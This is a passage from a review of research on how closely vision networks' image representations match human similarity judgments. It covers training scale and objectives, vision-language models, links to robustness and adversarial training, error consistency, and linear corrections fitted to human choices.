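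But within this leading group, adding more images hardly helped. Among the image/text networks, CLIP had the smallest training set, with 400 million images, and BASIC-L had the largest, with 6.6 billion. With 16 times as many images, BASIC-L scored 61.2%, against 61.1% for the best version of CLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore suspected that larger datasets would not close the remaining gap, and that training might need an additional form of supervision.

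The image/text networks lead only after the correction. Before it, a large version of CLIP scored 46.7%, well below an ordinary ResNet-50. Among the image/text networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people less. ViT-G/14, by contrast, scored 53.9% without correction. Image/text training therefore seems to give networks the information needed to predict human choices, but doesn't necessarily make them arrange images as people do. In simulations by Avitan and Golan, corrected scores often failed to identify the right network, which is another reason not to give much weight to differences within the leading group.

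Choosing the training images to suit human vision did not help either. EcoSet is a photograph collection whose designers hoped that networks trained on it would match human perception better than networks trained on ImageNet. After correction, AlexNet scored 51.3% when trained on EcoSet and 53.8% when trained on ImageNet. In their 2025 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested EcoSet networks again and found that these networks matched human similarity judgments very poorly.

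### Which concepts do networks represent well?

The average score hides large differences between concepts. To find them, the 2022 study kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle. It then sorted these triplets into 45 groups, one for each property VICE had recovered, by the strongest property in the pair people chose as most similar. A triplet of a cat, a dog and a candelabra would go into an animal group.

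The networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, especially if the networks were trained only on ImageNet. The ranking of networks also changed from concept to concept. Before any correction, image/text networks did well on the triplets in one animal group, and ImageNet networks did worst. For vehicles, image/text networks were among the worst and ResNets trained with cosine softmax were the best.

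The pattern was more regular after the linear correction, with image/text networks and ViT-G/14 coming first for almost every concept and leading by an especially large margin on sports. Their varied training data may explain this. A tennis racket and a football look different, but captions or a very large set of classes could give a network more evidence that they belong together.

Linear models could also use the representations of most networks to predict the properties that matter most in human judgments, explaining over 70% of the variation between objects. Their predictions were worse for less important properties. A network can therefore capture the broad distinctions that decide most random triplets but lack many of the finer ones.

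### Learning tasks give a different answer about size

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, studied how people learn rules from pictures rather than how they judge similarity. In one task, 91 people saw 120 photographs one at a time and decided which of two dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. The right answer depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was, as measured by the properties recovered from THINGS choices. In the other, 82 people made 60 choices between two photographs for a reward that depended on one of the same three properties. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so they had to generalize from the start.

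For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a linear model on the pictures a participant had already seen and their correct answers or rewards. They then measured how well the model's predictions about the next picture explained the participant's choices, including mistakes. CLIP networks took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the reward task.

Networks with more parameters predicted people's choices better (Spearman correlation 0.48), as did networks trained on more images (0.52). Demircan and colleagues call training-set size a core determinant of agreement with people. Their result on parameters directly contradicts the 2022 study. They suggest that learning tasks place greater demands on a representation than similarity judgments do.

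The scoring method probably matters too. The linear model learns which parts of the representation to use, so a network can score well without arranging its images as people do. The same is true of odd-one-out accuracy after a linear correction, on which networks with large training sets also do better. Across networks, the learning scores correlated at 0.54 with odd-one-out accuracy before correction and at 0.61 after it.

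The correlations with size and data also come from existing networks, where large size, large datasets and image/text training tend to occur together. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, the researchers compared networks trained on the same 15 million captioned images. At every size, networks trained with CLIP's objective predicted people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR's, and networks trained with both objectives did best. So the data alone can't explain CLIP's success, although a caption may give a network more information than a second copy of the photograph does.

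The two studies' findings on training data conflict less than they seem to. Both found that networks trained on very large collections of images were closer to human judgments than those trained only on ImageNet. The 2022 study found little further gain beyond 400 million images, and an overall correlation across 86 networks can't show whether the benefit levels off.

Demircan and colleagues also tested networks that other teams had adjusted with human data, using three methods. None consistently improved predictions of people's choices. Agreement with people on one task therefore may not carry over to another, even when both use the same photographs.

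### Larger classifiers can be less humanlike

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) give newer figures for unmodified networks. All the networks in their table are ViTs, so size is the only architectural difference that could confound the comparison.

| Network | Training | THINGS, unmodified | THINGS, after linear correction | Coarse Levels triplets, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | ImageNet labels | 39.3% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
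| ViT-B (medium) | ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 45.5% | 36.1% |
| ViT-L (large) | ImageNet labels | 34.8% | 44.4% | 35.5% |
| CapPa (medium) | Writing captions | 40.6% | 61.0% | 43.0% |
| SigLIP (medium) | Matching images and captions | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.9% |
| DINOv1 (medium) | ImageNet, no labels | 46.8% | 56.8% | 52.4% |
| DINOv2 (medium) | Larger image set, no labels | 51.2% | 60.5% | 57.4% |

The smallest of the three classifiers agreed with people most. It also beat the largest, ViT-L, on the older rating and arrangement datasets and on fine-grained Levels triplets (51.3% versus 40.8%). ViT-L did better only on class-boundary triplets. A gap of more than five points remained on THINGS after the linear correction, so poor weighting of otherwise good information doesn't fully explain the result.

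Size did not have this effect in SigLIP. A much larger version scored 44.2% on THINGS before correction and 61.7% after, almost the same as the medium version. One possible explanation is that ImageNet is too small and its labels too narrow to determine how a large network arranges broad categories. This is a guess, because SigLIP differs from the classifiers in both data and objective.

Among networks of the same size, the training objective still makes a large difference. DINOv2 matches human judgments best before correction, while the networks trained with captions improve most from it. CapPa gains 20 points, which suggests that its representations contain much of the necessary information in a form that plain cosine similarity does not capture. Training on more images may also help, since DINOv2 used a larger image set than DINOv1 and scores higher, but their training methods also differ.

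A study of a different kind of similarity, between photographs and distorted copies of them, supports the finding about size. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) used TID2013, a dataset in which people rated how much 24 kinds of distortion changed the appearance of 25 photographs. They measured how far each distortion moved a photograph in a ViT's representation space and correlated these distances with the human ratings. Larger ViTs agreed with people less. Showing a network the same images more times during training also lowered agreement, as did stronger data augmentation (altering the training images) and regularization (methods that discourage overfitting).

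When Hernández-Cámara and colleagues raised the number of different images from 1.3 million to 13 million but kept the total number of viewings the same, agreement with human judgments barely changed. Yet moving to the larger ImageNet did help ViTs on the odd-one-out task, and those networks came from the same public collection. Training on more kinds of object probably helps a network judge whether a lizard is like a dog, but there is no obvious reason why it should help a network judge how visible a blur is. However, the odd-one-out comparison did not keep the number of viewings the same, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

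### Changing only the labels

Experiments that change only one part of the training give stronger evidence than comparisons of finished networks. Mehta and Bonner changed only how the labels grouped the photographs, keeping the photographs, architecture and training settings the same. Their networks trained on eight broad classes scored well on THINGS, and the advantage of broad classes also held for ResNet-50, a ViT and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

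They then repeated the training with only ten photographs from each ImageNet class, 10,000 in all. Networks trained on this small set with broad classes agreed with people better than a network trained on about a million photographs with the usual 1,000 classes. For broad similarity, choosing the right labels can improve agreement more than using a hundred times as many images.

The results of the small-data experiment call for caution. The broad labels came from CLIP's representations, so the new networks benefited indirectly from CLIP's 400 million training images. Each label only names one of a few groups, so it carries very little information, but CLIP determined the groups. Hand-chosen groups also worked with the full set of photographs, which suggests that CLIP is not essential.

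The other problem is that Mehta and Bonner used label smoothing on every network, including the 1,000-class one. In the 2022 study, label smoothing cut a ResNet-50's odd-one-out accuracy by five points, so it may have weakened their baseline and exaggerated the benefit of broad classes. A weaker baseline can't explain the whole result, because the eight-class network also beat publicly available networks such as CLIP and DINOv3.

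### Vision-language models

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. The language model could make its judgments more humanlike, because language groups objects by what they are and what people do with them. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the Levels triplets to two versions of Google's Gemini, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better unmodified vision networks at all three levels, but did much worse than networks fine-tuned on human-like judgments.

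*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a more favourable result by Du and colleagues, who had an early Gemini model and the text-based ChatGPT-3.5 make odd-one-out choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects. A 66-dimensional model fitted to each set of choices produced interpretable properties, such as "animal-related", and closely resembled the one fitted to human choices. The text-based model's result suggests that much of the broad structure in THINGS is available from language alone.

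Vision-language models can also match people's sense of fine visual differences. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked several models to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. When the researchers averaged the ratings by rock type, vision-language models agreed most closely with people, followed by CLIP-style encoders and then ordinary classifiers. Larger models tended to do better, with notable exceptions.

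Part of the vision-language models' advantage came from colour. Sanders and colleagues converted each model's similarities into an eight-dimensional map of the rocks and checked how well each dimension matched a human one. On the red-green dimension, the correlation was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, but only 0.09 for a CLIP-style encoder and 0.01 for ResNet-50. All types of model did well on lightness. However, the researchers asked the vision-language models for explicit ratings, while for the other models they measured distances between representations. This may explain some of the difference, since a direct question about visual similarity lets a model focus on what matters for the task.

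*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found less benefit from language. It compared how 45 vision models and people group what they see, such as by shape, colour or meaning. Little of the structure in the image encoders of vision-language models appeared in the models' generated answers. Among the encoders, CLIP was the most humanlike on semantic odd-one-out choices but unremarkable on colour, while DINOv2 was the most humanlike on colour but only average on semantic choices. CLIP's lead over DINOv2 on semantic choices is the opposite of what the uncorrected scores in the 2025 paper would suggest, because DINOv2 beat every network trained with captions there.

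The same study concluded that the training objective, not the broad class of model, determines which kinds of grouping become humanlike. But networks with similar objectives can also differ. CLIP was about as accurate as people, and its mistakes overlapped with a person's almost as much as two people's mistakes overlap. SigLIP, also an image/text network, was more accurate than people but shared little of their pattern of mistakes.

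A benchmark by Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, shows how hard it can be to measure small differences between networks. People saw two pairs of images and chose the more similar pair. Four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP matched the majority choice on 58.5 to 63.5% of comparisons (guessing would give 50%). With only 100 image comparisons, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the benchmark can't rank the five networks. The human answers were also inconsistent. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, whether of images, words or a mixture, they agreed only 53% of the time.

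### Does the claim about scale still hold?

For odd-one-out judgments, the 2022 conclusion about parameters has held up and may have been too mild, since the larger ViT classifiers were less humanlike than the small one. It should not be generalized to all human behaviour, because larger networks better predicted how people learn and tended to do better on rock ratings. Neither result comes from an experiment that changed only size, so they don't show that size was the cause.

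Training on a much larger and more varied dataset than ImageNet usually brings networks closer to human judgments, particularly after a linear correction reweights the representation. Beyond several hundred million images, there is no good evidence that adding more of the same kind helps much. The number of images also matters less than what the network has to learn from them, as the eight-class networks show.

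The best supported part of the claim is that the training objective matters, because its effect appears in controlled comparisons of classifiers, in the networks trained on the same 15 million captioned images and in Mehta and Bonner's experiments. But no single objective produces the most humanlike network on every measure. One may agree best with people on broad categories, another on fine visual differences and another on colour.

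## Are networks that agree more with humans also more robust?

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human resemblance and robustness are correlated across 491 existing networks, none of which had been trained to match human similarity judgments. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a link should exist.

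### An argument from noisy communication

In this argument, a representation is a set of answers to yes-or-no questions of the form "is image $i$ closer to image $j$ than to image $k$?" Each question uses a triplet of images, which differs slightly from an odd-one-out triplet because one image serves as the reference. A set of $n$ images gives $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ questions, which is 3 for three images and 842,520 for 120. The answers don't include exact distances, so we can compare a system that uses 500 coordinates with a person.

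The misalignment $e$ between two systems is the share of questions that they answer differently. For example, the invented network places the lizard nearer to the leaf than to the dog, while people place it nearer to the dog. Both place the dog nearer to the lizard than to the leaf, and the leaf nearer to the lizard than to the dog. One answer in three differs, so $e$ is 1/3.

Now suppose a person can see a new object and the network can't. The person tries to convey where the object belongs by answering questions that compare it with objects familiar to both, and the network interprets each answer in its own space.

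1. If the two agree completely, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to $d \log n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of known objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths take this from earlier work on triplets.
2. If they disagree on a share $e$ of questions, each answer has probability $e$ of being the wrong way round for the network. The effect is the same as sending the answers down a noisy line that flips each bit with probability $e$.
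3. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, meaning the most useful information that each transmitted bit can carry:

$$C = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

4. Each useful bit therefore costs at least $1/C$ transmitted bits, and the number of answers needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d \log n}{1 - H(e)}$$

The cost rises slowly at first and then very steeply:

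| Misalignment $e$ | Capacity $C$ | Answers needed, relative to perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 34 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

Class labels can be converted into similarity judgments, since calling something a cat implies that it is closer to other cats than to dogs. So a network badly misaligned with people should need more labelled examples to learn a new class, which few-shot learning measures.

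The second half of the table is surprising. A listener who gets 90% of the answers reversed can flip them all and then do as well as one who gets 10% reversed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped relationship, in which networks with very high or very low alignment learn quickly and those in the middle learn slowly.

### How well does the argument apply to real networks?

The left side of the U depends on the learner using the fact that most of its answers are reversed. A simple classifier trained on a few labels has no step for detecting this. Probably no real network has mostly reversed answers either, because it would usually have to treat a cat as more like a candelabra than like a dog. The least humanlike networks on THINGS did little better than guessing, so their judgments were nearly unrelated to people's rather than opposed to them. According to the theory, such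 networks should be the worst few-shot learners.

The noisy-line model also assumes that the flips are random, but a network's disagreements with people are systematic. A network that relies on colour may misplace lizards every time but arrange fruit much as people do, so it could learn new kinds of fruit quickly despite a high overall $e$. The formula gives only a minimum number of answers, and a particular training method may need many more, so the network with the lower minimum won't necessarily learn faster in practice.

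The step from few-shot learning to robustness is even looser. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat a change in the type of image as a new task with no training examples. They define an adversarial example as an object whose similarities to known objects produce the most disagreement between the network and a person. Given this definition, and because they again treat disagreements as random, a network with less disagreement on average almost automatically has less in the worst case.

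Robustness tests, however, count wrong labels. A network could misjudge how similar a distorted image of a lizard is to many other images and still label it a lizard, or judge almost all of those similarities correctly and choose the wrong class. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that wrong labels are only a rough substitute for the disagreement in their theorem, and call their analysis of robustness preliminary. Their theory gives a reason to look for a correlation, but most of the evidence for robustness has to come from data.

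### The study of 491 networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths used more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people, covering the six image sets of Peterson and colleagues. They measured each network's agreement with these judgments by Pearson's correlation, which uses the actual sizes of the similarities, by Spearman's rank correlation, and by the share of matching triplet answers. The last two measures were almost interchangeable (correlation of 0.992 across networks).

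The researchers measured few-shot learning by training simple classifiers on each network's representations of CIFAR-100 pictures, with between 1 and 80 examples per class. The five most humanlike networks did far better than the five closest to the average, regardless of the number of examples. The researchers measured robustness using published accuracies on three test sets. The table groups the networks by Pearson's correlation.

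| Test set | Five most humanlike | Five nearest the average | Five least humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (natural adversarial examples) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The other two measures of agreement put the groups in the same order, though with smaller gaps. For instance, the group that was most humanlike by triplet agreement scored 44.6% on ImageNet-A, and the middle group scored 18.4%.

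These differences look large, but each group contains only five networks, and the groups may differ in ordinary accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore also calculated partial correlations across all 491 networks, which estimate how strongly agreement with people is related to robustness among networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Pearson agreement | Spearman agreement | Triplet agreement |
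|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

All nine correlations are positive but small, and most are statistically significant (the 0.07 is not, and the 0.09 is borderline). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so agreement with people accounts for about 4 to 8% of the remaining variation on ImageNet-A and at most 2.5% on the other two sets. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 with performance on each of the three sets, so it predicts how a network will do on sketches much better than agreement with people does.

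None of these tests involves adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes computed to fool a network, so the study provides no evidence on whether humanlike networks resist them. The photographs in ImageNet-A are unmodified, hence the phrase "natural adversarial attacks" in the published abstract.

### Is the U-shape real?

In all three robustness tests, the networks that agreed least with humans did better than those with average agreement. To test for a U-shaped relationship across all 491 networks, Sucholutsky and Griffiths squared the difference between each network's agreement with humans and the average agreement. Few-shot accuracy was much more closely related to this squared difference than to agreement itself. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the correlations with the squared difference were 0.16 to 0.19, slightly above the correlations with agreement itself.

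This supports a U-shape in the data, but not necessarily the one the theory predicts. The theory puts the low point where $e$ is one half, while the test puts it at the average of the 491 networks. These points are the same only if the average network agrees with people no better than a coin toss would.

ImageNet accuracy may also explain part of the pattern. Agreement with people has a weak U-shaped relationship with ImageNet accuracy too, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths say they corrected the linear correlations for accuracy but don't say this about the U-shaped relationships.

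A simpler explanation for the left side of the U is that some modern, well-trained networks happen to organize images in unhumanlike ways. *Words are all you need?* (2022) compared 569 models with human similarity judgments and found that BEiT (a vision transformer) and EfficientNet (a convolutional network) were highly accurate on ImageNet but agreed poorly with people. Swin (a transformer) and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) did well on both. Versions of all four are among the 491 networks. If strong networks like BEiT cluster at one end of the scale, strong ones like Swin at the other, and older and weaker ones in the middle, that would produce a U for reasons unrelated to reversed answers.

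### What else could produce the correlation?

**Training data** is the most obvious candidate. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe all their networks as pretrained on the standard ImageNet, but several on their list also learned from much larger collections. These include eight networks trained with a method called Noisy Student and six with one called SWSL. The two methods used 300 million and 940 million images respectively, according to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021).

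Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks on 17 sets of distorted or stylized pictures and found that training on more data had the largest effect on robustness, ahead of architecture. Networks trained on very large collections also tend to agree with people more, at least after a linear correction. The extra data could make networks both more robust and more likely to agree with people, without either causing the other. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy may not rule this out, because varied data can help more with unusual pictures than with ordinary ones.

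**Augmentation**, the alteration of training images, can mislead in the same way. In the same study, three versions of the self-supervised network SimCLR did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass filtered pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found that supervised networks trained on the same alterations did just as well, which suggests that the robustness came from the augmentation rather than from self-supervised learning.

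**Related networks** make the evidence look stronger than it is. About 40 of the 491 networks are versions of one transformer design, XCiT, that differ in things like size and image resolution. Significance tests treat each network as an independent observation, but versions of the same design are likely to be similar in both robustness and agreement with people. The number of independent observations is unclear, but it must be well below 491.

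Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for robustness and for learning from few examples. The claim that alignment isn't necessary is well supported, because some robust networks don't resemble people. The claim that it is often sufficient is harder to defend. It is true if it means only that the few most humanlike networks in this collection were robust, but a comparison of already trained networks can't show that making a network more humanlike would make it robust.

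### Other kinds of resemblance

Networks can resemble people in ways other than their similarity judgments. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) examined several of these and removed some of the confounds by comparing 48 networks that differed only in training method. All were ResNet-50s trained without outside images.

One of their measures was shape bias. It uses pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as the outline of a bear filled with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of correct answers (bear or clock) that match the shape. People average 0.96, while the standard ResNet-50 scores 0.21. If resembling people helped in general, networks with more shape bias should have been more robust.

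The results were mixed at best:

- Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.
- The network that did best on ImageNet-A had a shape bias of only 0.17.
- Shape bias did go with better recognition of sketches and renditions among networks without adversarial training, which makes sense because such pictures lack the usual textures.
- Networks that could recognize some objects from fine detail alone, something people can hardly do, tended to be better on nearly every type of test except adversarial perturbations.

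Many correlations reported in earlier work disappeared when the networks compared all had the same architecture. Others held only among adversarially trained networks or only among networks trained in other ways. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that resistance to adversarial perturbations was unrelated to accuracy on most of the other test sets, so even a strong link with one kind of robustness would be little evidence of a link with the others.

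In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested the robustness of 118 networks to perturbations, using a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. They also scored each network on 106 benchmarks, which covered resemblance to brain activity and behaviour as well as ordinary task performance. Average resemblance was only weakly correlated with robustness, but some individual benchmarks predicted robustness well, particularly those that measure how strongly a network responds to texture or shape. With so many benchmarks, a few high correlations are expected by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the benchmarks with high correlations measure related properties.

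These differences are less puzzling because measures of how closely networks resemble humans often disagree. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 such measures across 80 networks and found an average correlation of 0.198. In a comparison of 42 networks, odd-one-out agreement was more closely related to how well a network predicts activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than to other measures of behaviour. A network that ranks as highly humanlike on one measure can rank near the bottom on another.

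*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) also reports that networks whose representations are more similar to human brain scans tend to generalize better and to resemble other networks more. The same confounds apply, since a better training set could improve all three. So whether "humanlike" networks are more robust can be answered only for particular measures and tests.

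### Do robust networks fail on the same images as people?

If robustness came from seeing as people do, the most robust networks should also make humanlike mistakes. Researchers usually test this with error consistency, which asks whether a network and a person get the same images wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

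Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 80% of images, they would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38.

Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a controlled lab experiment. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The best networks matched or beat human accuracy on most of the 17 image sets, and one vision transformer trained on 14 million images beat people on average across all 17, although people would presumably have done better with more time. There was still a large gap in error consistency. Networks made different errors from people but much the same errors as one another, even when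 their training methods had little in common. More training data narrowed this gap on some image sets but not others.

This is fairly direct evidence that a network can become robust without becoming humanlike. But Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that differences in accuracy limit the error consistency score, $\kappa$. If a person is right on 90% of images and a network on 70%, they can agree on at most 80%, which caps $\kappa$ at about 0.41. If one of them makes no errors, $\kappa$ is zero whatever the other does. A network that becomes more robust than people can therefore look less humanlike just because it makes fewer mistakes.

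The scores are also noisy. With 400 images, the margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, roughly the gap Geirhos and colleagues found between people and networks. Klein and colleagues reanalysed those data and concluded that the overall gap is probably real, but that many of the reported differences between individual networks are not statistically significant.

How hard the pictures are for people also matters. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* used the same human data but sorted 65 combinations of distortion and severity by how much they lowered human accuracy. It left out those that reduced people to guessing, since errors made by guessing carry no information. On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers did, although the transformers were usually more accurate on undistorted pictures. On very difficult pictures, the transformers'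 errors were more humanlike, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' errors had almost nothing in common with people's. Image/text networks such as CLIP were the most consistently humanlike, but no network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

### Does adversarial training make networks more humanlike?

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images and uses no human judgments, so any increase in the network's agreement with humans would be a side effect of robustness.

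Early evidence came from gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect a network's error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained ones follow edges and other features that people notice. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) gives a related example, in which making large changes to a picture to push a robust network toward another class produces recognizable features of that class. This doesn't happen with an ordinary network. But as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes, researchers have mostly relied on looking at such pictures to claim that robust networks see as people do.

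Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, replaced this with a test on people. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network represented the image in nearly the same way as a chosen photograph. They then asked people whether the image looked more like the photograph or the original noise. If the network ignores the same things people ignore, people should choose the photograph.

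| ImageNet network | Chose the photograph, ordinary training | Chose the photograph, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 95.5% |

Few experiments in this field produce differences this large. But Nanda and colleagues then changed the search to find images that the network represented like the photograph but that looked as different from it as possible, using an automatic estimate of how different two pictures look to people. In this worst-case search, robust networks did almost as badly as ordinary ones, with resemblance close to zero. Adversarial training seems to make the images found by a simple search look right to people, without removing the ones that look wrong.

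A study by Feather and colleagues, summarized in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), supports the same conclusion. People tried to name the objects in images constructed to match a network's internal activity. When the images matched the later layers, people did little better than guessing, and this held for more than a dozen networks. Adversarial training helped more than any other change, but people still recognized the images less reliably than the network did in every case. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that people recognize such images more easily when other networks recognize them too. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that are specific to it and that the task doesn't require it to ignore.

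Agreeing more with humans doesn't improve every kind of robustness. Geirhos and colleagues compared five ResNet-50s and found that those with stronger adversarial training relied more on shape, as people do. But these networks were also more vulnerable to random damage to the picture, and rotating pictures by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

### Testing robust networks where they disagree

Networks and people mostly give the same answer on ordinary photographs because the answer is obvious. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues therefore built images on which two robust networks confidently disagree (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026). When one network labels an image "lion" and the other "race car", at least one of them must disagree with any given person, so each image exposes a mistake that ordinary photographs might never reveal.

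The study used four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each image, it assigned different categories to two of the networks and searched for a picture that each network would confidently put in its own assigned category. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, which kept the results object-like. Earlier searches for images that robust networks would classify differently had changed the pixels directly and often produced images that people couldn't recognize.

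The final set had 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each image. They chose between the two categories and said how confident they were.

| Network | Agreement with people on images built to target it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

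Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way, or when people were certain of their answers.

Part of this result follows from the design. Exactly one of the two networks in each comparison matches the human answer, so the four scores must average about 50%. The design doesn't determine how the matches are divided among the networks. If one network had shared people's category boundaries, it would have matched nearly all the answers in its comparisons, and the others would have scored lower. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose answers followed one network's predictions. That network scored 85.5 to 87.9%, even on images built to target it, whereas no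 network stood out in the real data.

Taking confidence into account helped a little. The two convolutional networks tended to prefer the category that people chose when both were confident, but the relationship was weak.

Images made to target a network expose that network's particular quirks, so Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained networks that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, well above guessing. Two of these robust networks agreed with each other about as often, 67.2% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The images still came from disagreements between similar classifiers, so the networks would probably agree with people more often on a more typical set of difficult pictures.

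Among the 17 networks, those that best resisted adversarial perturbations did not agree noticeably more with people, though a sample this small could hide a moderate correlation. Reznik and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear relationship to how little adversarial training requires. A network's answer only has to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. This constrains the network in a tiny region around each training photograph, but not in the large space between a typical lion and a typical race car, where people still have clear opinions.

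All 21 networks in the experiment were adversarially trained, so it can't show whether ordinary networks would have done better or worse. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared the two, using small, simple pictures on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed. People usually agreed with the robust one. Adversarial training can therefore bring a network closer to human judgment while leaving it far from agreeing with people about what an unusual picture shows.

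## Does a linear correction toward human judgments improve generalization?

A more direct test than comparing finished networks is to make one network's representations of images more humanlike and see whether its performance changes. The simplest way is a linear correction, which leaves the network frozen and multiplies its representations by a matrix $W$ fitted to human choices. Researchers had used such corrections mainly to predict people's judgments, but the corrected representations can also replace the originals in other tasks.

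### How a matrix changes the odd one out

Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, one for texture and one for animacy (whether it shows an animal). The lizard is at (3, 1), the leaf at (3, −1) and the dog at (1, 1). The fitting procedure measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose $W$ multiplies texture by 0.5 and animacy by 2.

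| Closest pair | Odd one out | Dot product before | Dot product after |
|---|---|---|---|
| lizard, leaf | dog | 8 | −1.75 |
| lizard, dog | leaf | 4 | 4.75 |
| dog, leaf | lizard | 2 | −3.25 |

The correction changes the odd one out from the dog to the leaf. This example relies on dot products. Cosine similarity, which ignores the magnitude of each list, would make the leaf the odd one out even before the correction.

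To find a suitable $W$, the fitting procedure minimizes the alignment loss

$$L_{\text{global}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p_s$$

where $p_s$ is the softmax probability of the human answer to triplet $s$. If people choose the leaf, the correction raises that probability from about 2% to over 99%, and the triplet's contribution to the loss falls from 4.0 to 0.002.

Real networks rarely have a single coordinate for animacy. A full matrix $W$ can still make the correction because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, which lets $W$ stretch or shrink the space in any direction.

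Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths used a simpler version, with one weight per coordinate, in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). With weights fitted to all six of their image sets, the network explained 60% of the variation in human ratings, up from 30% without them. Weights fitted to one set worked badly on others. With weights fitted to animals, the network explained only 2% of the variation in ratings of furniture, compared with 19% without correction.

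In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) fitted a full matrix to people's choices about which of two bird photographs was more like a third. The original network predicted 67.8% of the choices. Fitting one weight per coordinate raised this to 78.0%, and the best matrix reached 90.3%. Both studies tested how well the corrected network predicted people's judgments, but not whether it recognized images better.

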